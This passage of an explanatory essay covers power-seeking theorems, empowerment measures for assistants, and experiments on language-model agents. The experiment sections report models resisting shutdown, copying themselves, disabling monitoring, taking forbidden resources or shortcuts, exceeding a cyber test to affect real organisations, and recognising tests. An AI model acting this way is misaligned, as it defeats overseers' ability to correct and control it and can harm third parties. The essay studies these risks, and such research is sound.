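If the theorem predicts real behaviour, then avoiding shutdown isn't much of a danger, since a designer can build a Dreamland. The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but notes that it gives up the counting argument. If 101 similar states can be worth no more to an agent than one, then we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

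POWER can account for this if a researcher chooses reward functions that always give the 101 states the same reward. The cell's POWER is then 0.50, as before. But this doesn't fix the theorems, because "most" also includes the rearrangements in which 101 unrelated states share a reward and the dream states all have different rewards. To exclude those rearrangements, someone has to decide which states an agent is likely to treat alike, which is the same difficulty as with the light switches in the study.

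### An agent with random desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumption Thorstad rejects. He supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, treats its desires as a random draw, and asks what we could then predict about its choices.

In a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, however different the actions' consequences are. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more actions, or when one choice leads to another.

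The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with more certain results. Suppose it can press one of three buttons. Two have certain results, and the third leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability. If the values of all six outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, each certain button is the best choice about 36% of the time and the uncertain one about 28%. The uncertain button is best less often because its expected value is an average of four numbers, which is seldom very high or very low.

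The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. It keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, it keeps its desires two times in three.

Finally, the agent tends to make choices that leave it more choices later, and this bias can be very strong. Suppose somebody offers it a different prize every day for 100 days, and taking a prize ends the game. Unless the first prize is its favourite, the agent should wait, so it waits on the first day 99% of the time. The bias comes from the same kind of counting as in the hall.

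Even so, the option that leads to more choices can be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many further choices.

Keeping options open can also conflict with leaving less to chance. In Russian roulette, for example, the agent has to risk its life to get more choices. Gallow suggests that an agent that improves its own thinking may not know what it will choose afterwards, and that a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying. But if the agent can make a plan and be sure of carrying it out, having many possible plans adds no uncertainty. When the result depends on how people respond,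 though, the plan that keeps more options open may also be less predictable.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or improved thinking. He therefore concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

### When power predicts behaviour

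Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that the thesis has more truth in it than this suggests. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He also assumes random goals, but only in a weak sense. No outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent wants, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

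If one choice makes available everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to take it, since the agent can't do worse and may do better. If a choice widens the range of options in every direction, so that the agent is more likely to get whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to take it.

Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it were dead. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening the range in every direction, although Tarsney says this takes a lot of idealisation.

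Gallow said that power is trivially useful if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney answers that his results go beyond this definition because they also concern what an agent would give up for power. An agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome for a chance at a more powerful position, and will accept a small enough risk if that position is better in every direction.

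Much of the disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow comes from how they describe outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach 20 end-states, and a free key would let it reach one more. Tarsney treats the first 20 outcomes as the same with or without the key, so no goal gives the agent a reason to refuse it. Gallow treats reaching an end-state with the key and reaching it without the key as different outcomes, because the agent might care how it got there. Taking the key then allows 21 outcomes, and refusing it allows 20 different ones. If the agent values each outcome independently, about 49% of random desires favour refusing the key.

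Gallow's description allows for things agents might care about, such as the time and trouble of getting the key. But it treats every such difference as being as important as the outcome. If an agent cares mostly about the outcome, Tarsney's description is more accurate.

The pattern Tarsney relies on is also rare, since real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One machine lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. These are the agent's chances of a good outcome:

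| What the agent wants | Machine that rules one out | Machine that favours one |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please should use the first machine, and one that is hard to please should use the second. Neither machine gives more power in a sense that would let us predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

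The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better than this for an agent that maximises expected value, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The tendency to seek power therefore predicts an AI's behaviour best when the AI has a good chance of gaining overwhelming control. It predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

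### From more options to control over humanity

The argument that AI systems could cause a catastrophe depends on more than a tendency to keep options open. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that many goals reward power-seeking, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned AI systems could gain control of key levers of power. It also argues that these systems would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and would seek power more openly once deployed.

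Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which this kind of argument requires. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Turner and colleagues' results are mainly about shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try.

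He is right about what the theorems cover. Beyond the theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others.

One possible reply is that if an AI acts to stop people from shutting it down, they lose some control, even if its goals require nothing else from them. Avoiding shutdown would then disempower people, but only a little. An AI could copy itself to another computer, or persuade its operators to leave it on, without taking over anything else.

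Whether an AI would go further depends partly on whether its power comes at our expense. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. The risk is therefore greatest from an AI whose goals conflict with ours, and the theorems don't show how likely such a conflict is.

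Even an AI whose goals conflict with ours might do better with people around. Gallow argues that a world without humans could offer it fewer choices, since other agents tend to give it more decisions to make, and that the outcome of trying to remove us might depend on our response in ways it couldn't predict. Both points cast doubt on the idea that removing humanity would keep the most options open. They are less reassuring if the AI expected to win easily, because our response would then be fairly predictable and do it little harm.

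Gallow also warns that being more likely to seek power isn't the same as being likely to seek it. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Tarsney answers that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how often such an agent would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating that requires a well-founded estimate of which goals real AI systems are likely to have, and none of these theorems provides one.

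## Do today's AI systems preserve their own options?

The theorems about power-seeking describe idealised agents, but researchers can now test the same idea on language-model agents. In these systems, a language model like those behind chatbots reads files, runs commands and carries out multi-step tasks. Researchers can give such an agent a task, provide a way for it to keep its options open, and record whether the agent uses it.

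An agent's capability (what it can do) is different from its propensity (what it tends to do). *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a capability test from December 2024 in which Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs and tried to disable the system that monitored it in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1% of runs. So o1 could recognise such steps as useful, but the test didn't measure how often it would take them in ordinary work.

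### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

The best-known tests of whether AI models tend to resist shutdown come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

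An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to shutdown to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that the model should shut down even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown ahead of everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an investigation from July 2025, looked for the cause in a close copy of Palisade's early test. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would stop it from finishing. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

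| Instructions and timing | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over the maths problems | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 93% of runs counted as non-compliant include any in which the model did something other than immediately ask for the next problem, such as trying to save its work, so they were not necessarily sabotage. In the second version, every non-compliant run included reasoning about completing the task or not losing progress. The reasoning also often included the possibility that dealing with the shutdown was the real puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

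The last version is the most informative about motives. An agent that valued its own options for their own sake should resist shutdown both before and after finishing the maths problems, because it would lose those options either way. Gemini resisted only when it still had work to do. This doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on, since even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3%. Chin also reports that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would never run again. Google DeepMind's replacement test included a clear order of priorities, which may have outweighed a weak preference for staying on.

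A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. The reader argued that clear instructions outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the model had a reason to stay on only for this particular task, which isn't evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The two agree on most of the facts. The results support the idea that a model may keep its options open as a means to an assigned goal, but they give little evidence that it values those options in themselves.

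Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He denies that this is good evidence that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Palisade tested only one task, which involved no serious harm. Most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's clearer wording eliminated the remaining resistance in the models it tested. The point about harm is the strongest, because a model might interrupt a shutdown to finish its assigned work but not to hurt anyone. The point about wording is weaker because Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4.

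### Seven jobs with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed tests to avoid these ambiguities. Each test gives the agent an ordinary job, documents that describe the official way to do it, and a shortcut that the instructions don't mention.

| The agent's job | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve |
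| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a higher-priority account assigned to someone else |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save the progress of a training run before it ends | Interfere with cost or shutdown controls |
| Submit an analysis before the machine closes down | Interfere with the machine's shutdown |
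| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for future sessions |

The last two come closest to an agent preserving its own options. Most of the others involve taking resources or removing limits to get the job done.

Ten models did each job under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the files and records to see what the agent had done, so the score didn't depend on the agent's own account. With two corrections by hand, the total was 86 runs with a shortcut, or 5.1%. The effects that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report imply these counts for the eight conditions:

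| Condition | Status of the shortcut | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Someone is watching | Forbidden, useful | 6 |
| Vague rules | Unclear, useful | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Critical stakes in existential terms | Forbidden, useful | 3 |
| Permission | Permitted, useful | 17 |
| Permission without benefit | Permitted, useless | 1 |
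| Official route doesn't work | Forbidden, necessary | 37 |

In 18 of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% figure, the agent had permission, so the figure is not a rate of disobedience. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%). When the official route didn't work, the rate was 17.6%, 15.7 percentage points above the ordinary condition. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

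In one of the blocked runs, the cloud budget was still 500 credits short after the agent had tried everything the rules allowed. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, account for 57 of the 86 shortcuts (66.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one, and the eight models other than Gemini did so in 2.2% of their runs. Three jobs (the cloud budget, the software release and the closing machine) account for 73 of the shortcuts. When the researchers reran the two Gemini models on those three jobs with the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report being stuck. Apparently, the models would usually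 stop when stopping was clearly acceptable.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

An agent might take a shortcut for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, such as misreading the rules, copying a pattern from its training, or trying a tool just because it is there. The two conditions with permission help separate these explanations, because both allow the shortcut but it helps with the job in only one. The count fell from 17 when the shortcut helped to 1 when it didn't. If agents took shortcuts because they had permission or liked trying tools, the two rates should be similar.

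This is fairly good evidence that the behaviour is instrumental, and it counts against the idea that the systems collect options as an end in itself. An agent that did would have a reason to take spare credits or keep a machine running even when its job didn't require it.

A separate review of the 86 cases, done mostly by other language models, fits this explanation. In 83 of them, it found that the agent took a shortcut to complete the job, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. The remaining three of the 86 look like scoring errors, and all three come from the job on the closing machine, one of the two jobs closest to self-preservation.

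But the contrast concerns usefulness for one assigned job, while instrumental convergence is a claim about many different final goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their results don't confirm instrumental convergence, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

### What developers report about newer models

The companies that build these models publish system cards, which describe each model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether an agent stays within its limits. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards that it uses in its products:

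| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the testing system instead of the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made unauthorised transactions in a simulated workplace | 38.0% | 6.8% |

The transactions are the closest of these to acquiring resources. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra also sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated processes broader permissions than the job required. OpenAI says most such behaviour in coding happens because the model is eager to finish and interprets the user's permission broadly, which is similar to what Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw. The model wasn't threatened with shutdown in any of these tests, so they provide little evidence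 about self-preservation. OpenAI also cautions that a rate of zero in one test doesn't show that a model will respect every limit elsewhere.

Some of the most worrying evidence came from an accident during testing. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An agent can exceed its assignment like this without trying to preserve itself. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

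### Estimating empowerment from text

All these tests depend on somebody thinking of a shortcut in advance. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes measuring an agent's influence without listing what it might do. The method estimates the agent's effective empowerment, which here means how much an observer can learn about later states from the actions the agent actually chooses.

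With text, the difficulty is that many different sentences can describe the same state. Their method, EELMA, deals with this in four steps:

1. Record many runs, and pair each observation and action with a randomly chosen later observation.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers with a language model, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Train neural networks to pick out the true later observation from a set of others, once with the action as a clue and once without it.
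4. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences.

Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly in a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their estimates had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. Agents that reasoned step by step before acting scored much higher than those that didn't. On the grid, turning this reasoning off reduced the estimate from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

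They then tested four models on simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment also earned more task reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Empowerment and reward were unrelated on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. The correlation was only 0.39 when all the sites were pooled.

The measure fails in ways already seen with simpler agents. On the forum site, one model left the simulation for real websites in about 40% of its runs. It failed its tasks but scored well because its actions led to many different pages. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher by making invalid requests that produced a variety of error messages. These requests gave the models a lot of control over which error message they received, but that control was useless, as it was with the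 1,000-setting dial.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the score could detect an agent gaining access. An agent had to find a username and password and log in to a shop's administration page. Entering valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.094. (An estimate of empowerment can be negative even though real empowerment can't.) The score could help a monitor find the moments when an agent suddenly becomes able to do more. But logging in was part of the job, so the monitor would still have to check whether the agent was allowed to do it. The score mainly measures capability and, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, high empowerment doesn't mean that an agent seeks power.

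### What this says about more capable systems

More capable models do not consistently preserve their options more, or less, than weaker ones. In Palisade's study, the most capable models resisted shutdown most often. Yet GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, and GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits more often than its weaker predecessor. Training seems to matter at least as much as capability, so we can't predict the next model's behaviour from its capability alone.

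A more capable agent can find more shortcuts, including some its designers didn't know about. Blocking the official route had the largest effect in *Instrumental Choices*, so a stronger agent could use known shortcuts only rarely and still cause trouble when it gets stuck on a hard task.

Low rates also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear signs of this in 1,680 runs, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little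 or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a low rate of misconduct might reflect good values or only good behaviour under observation.

The tests also leave out agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming control, the situation in which Tarsney's results predict power-seeking most strongly. The jobs in *Instrumental Choices* are short, with no lasting memory, no other agents and no irreversible consequences. An agent's choice to borrow or decline 500 credits for a job doesn't show whether it would take over a company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which tests on smaller models could miss.

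## Does an assistant help people by widening their options?

An AI that protects its own options may come into conflict with people, so some researchers would have it protect people's options instead. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested this in 2017 as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require robots in his stories to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Such laws rely on words like "harm", which are hard to define for a machine. Salge and Polani's alternative used three quantities that a robot could in principle calculate: the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the person's influence over the robot. These roughly match protection, self-preservation and obedience. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier design for companions in computer games that used the companion's influence over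 the player. Salge and Polani reversed the direction of influence.

An assistant that widens a person's options doesn't need to know what that person wants. Most assistants try to infer a person's goal from their actions, which goes wrong when people act irrationally or when their real goal isn't one the assistant has considered. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) justifies widening options instead by appealing to instrumental convergence. If having more options helps with most goals, then giving someone more options will usually help them. Instrumental convergence is therefore the main argument for this kind of assistance as well as the basis for the worry about power-seeking AI, so doubts about it weaken both.

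### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that guesses the goal might choose B and open only that. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

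They add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. In one simulation, a person stands in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The robot can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each method:

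| How the robot decides | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference typically failed because the robot put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither acted again. The empowerment method avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference did when it guessed correctly from a short list. Du and colleagues accept that inferring the goal is better when the list of candidate goals is short and includes the right one.

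They also tested the method on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A program called a copilot could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included this measure and 17% when it didn't. Both copilots were also rewarded for successful landings, although neither could see the flags.

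This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it increased their autonomy. Players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Players' comments suggested that they gained stability and lost some sideways control. The bonus also measures the range of places the lander can reach, whether the player or the copilot is steering.

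When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering kept more places within the lander's reach than landing would have, so the copilot preserved the player's options even though the player wanted to land.

### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator of the environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They call the agent it helps the leader, and measure the leader's choice in three ways:

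1. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
2. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so likely and unlikely states no longer count equally.
3. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to calculate.

In one small grid, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch without knowing about the apple. Du and colleagues' method opened the door with a lookahead of 3 steps, but not with 1 or 12.

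A second grid had an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, which the leader could reach unaided. Some helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few choices. With a longer horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper kept out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute the blocking to these settings, and in their grid they were right. However, a longer horizon probably helps there because the leader can walk back out of the corridor. It wouldn't help with the one-way door to the cell in the hall example.

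Rewarding helpers for the leader's immediate choice worked well in two larger tests. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In the second, a game of tag, three helpers trained on immediate choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the choice measure gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when the leader is caught.

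These measures are based on what the leader tends to do, so a high score can reflect indecision rather than having options. If someone chooses between an excellent door and a poor one, and takes the excellent one 99% of the time, the entropy of that choice is about 0.08 bits. If both doors are equally mediocre, so that each is chosen half the time, it is 1 bit. A helper that maximised immediate choice would therefore have a reason to make the excellent door worse.

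*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made a version of empowerment easier to learn in larger environments. The assistant practises alongside a person, and neural networks learn from records of these sessions to predict later states. One prediction is based on the current state and the actions of both the person and the assistant, while the other leaves out the person's action. The assistant's reward is the first prediction's score minus the second's, so it is larger when the person's action reveals more about what happens later. This version, called effective empowerment, depends on what the person actually does.

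### An assistant that writes the predictable code

The first tests of assistance by empowerment mostly used grids and simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then makes a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

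Their training method, Empower, needs only finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and has a language model estimate how likely the following text was, given what came before. The training example is the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

A token is a short piece of text, p is the language model's probability estimate, and η is a threshold the researchers choose. Setting η at 0.32 means the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 97% and 50%, the running products are 98%, 93%, 90% and 45%. The continuation therefore includes the first three tokens and stops before the fourth, where the program could easily have gone another way.

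Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants with simulated programmers, played by larger language models, on 554 competition problems. At each turn, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens. The researchers summarise the improvement as an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Their detailed results show a smaller gain. Here the baseline is an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens, wherever they lead:

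| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with baseline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 151% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 107% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 191% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 72% |

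The success rate rose by about 107% on average, and only one of the six pairings comes close to 192%. With Llama as the programmer, the baseline was also weaker than the same assistants with no extra training. The best untrained version of Qwen3 8B solved 19.8% of the problems, only slightly fewer than the 21.8% with Empower. Still, Empower had the highest success rate in all six pairings, which is strong evidence that it helps simulated programmers.

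The study with real people was smaller. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two programming problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

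We can't tell how much of this preference came from empowerment. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People may simply like an assistant that interrupts less. Ellis and colleagues also set η at 4 bits for this study because people preferred that setting in a pilot, so a training example needed a probability of only about 6%. A choice between two equally likely continuations uses 1 bit, so one example could contain three such choices. The assistant may therefore have made some of the decisions that the method was meant to leave to people.

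### How close is this to empowerment?

Ellis and colleagues connect their rule to effective empowerment, which for a programmer is the mutual information between the next token the programmer writes and the text that comes later. They use the fact that this can't be greater than the entropy of the next token:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

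If a language model can predict what the programmer will write, the entropy of that text is low, so the programmer's influence at that point must also be low. The programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write that text and has more time for the rest.

The original definition would give a very different answer because it counts everything the programmer could type, however unlikely. An editor accepts any of about 100 characters at every moment, so the programmer would have about 6.6 bits per keystroke, whether the next line was routine or the most important in the program. Using actual behaviour solves this problem, but the assistant must then predict what people will do, which is close to inferring what they want.

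The inequality also implies only that predictable text gives a person little influence, not that unpredictable text gives them much. The wording of a comment in a program may be hard to predict but have almost no effect on the code that follows, yet an assistant following the rule would stop there for the programmer to decide. The method also estimates each entropy from one piece of text, so the estimate can be far off in any particular case.

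The rule relies on the assumption that skipping predictable text will bring the programmer to a more important decision, and it never calculates how much influence the programmer will have after accepting a suggestion. The assumption is plausible for code, and Ellis and colleagues present the link as approximate. The mutual information between the next token and later text helps to explain why the rule makes sense, but the results mainly show the benefits of an assistant that stops when it is no longer confident. They don't show what would happen if a capable AI tried to maximise a person's empowerment directly.

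### Helping one person at another's expense

Widening one person's options can narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has trouble finding one. This can happen even if the assistant has no goal of limiting other people's options and no information about those people.

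They measure the harm by comparing the assistant with another assistant in the same environment:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the reference. If the total is 30 bits with the reference assistant and 24 with the trained one, D is 6, and the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Because the measure uses empowerment, it can detect losses of control that a count of reachable states misses.

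Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this harm must occur. A tradeoff action raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, when both include later effects. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, with later actions counting for less, and let δ be the least that each one costs the bystander. Let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else that differs between the two assistants. The bystander is disempowered whenever

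η × δ > ε

If an assistant takes ten extra tradeoff actions and a bystander loses at least half a bit from each, the bystander loses at least 5 bits in total. If the bystander gains at most 3 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 2 bits. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will take such actions. But it shows that the outcome depends on the assistant's behaviour as well as the environment.

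To measure how often harm occurs, Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way. They trained assistants with different abilities. Some maximised the user's empowerment and others inferred the user's goal:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment | Bystander disempowered: goal inference |
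|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants that maximised empowerment harmed the bystander in 27% to 56% of the grids. They did no worse than the goal-inferring assistants here, and did much better when the assistant had the most power. Their calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may have given them less reason to stop it.

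The assistants caused this harm in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, since freeing it did nothing for the user. This last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant, so the result depends on the choice of baseline, as it does with side-effect penalties.

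One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further grids. In 106 of them, the ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 grids and had no significant effect in the rest, while the user collected less reward. It also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a busy street. Someone must also decide how much each person's options should count, since they need not be weighted equally.

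### Are options almost all that people need?

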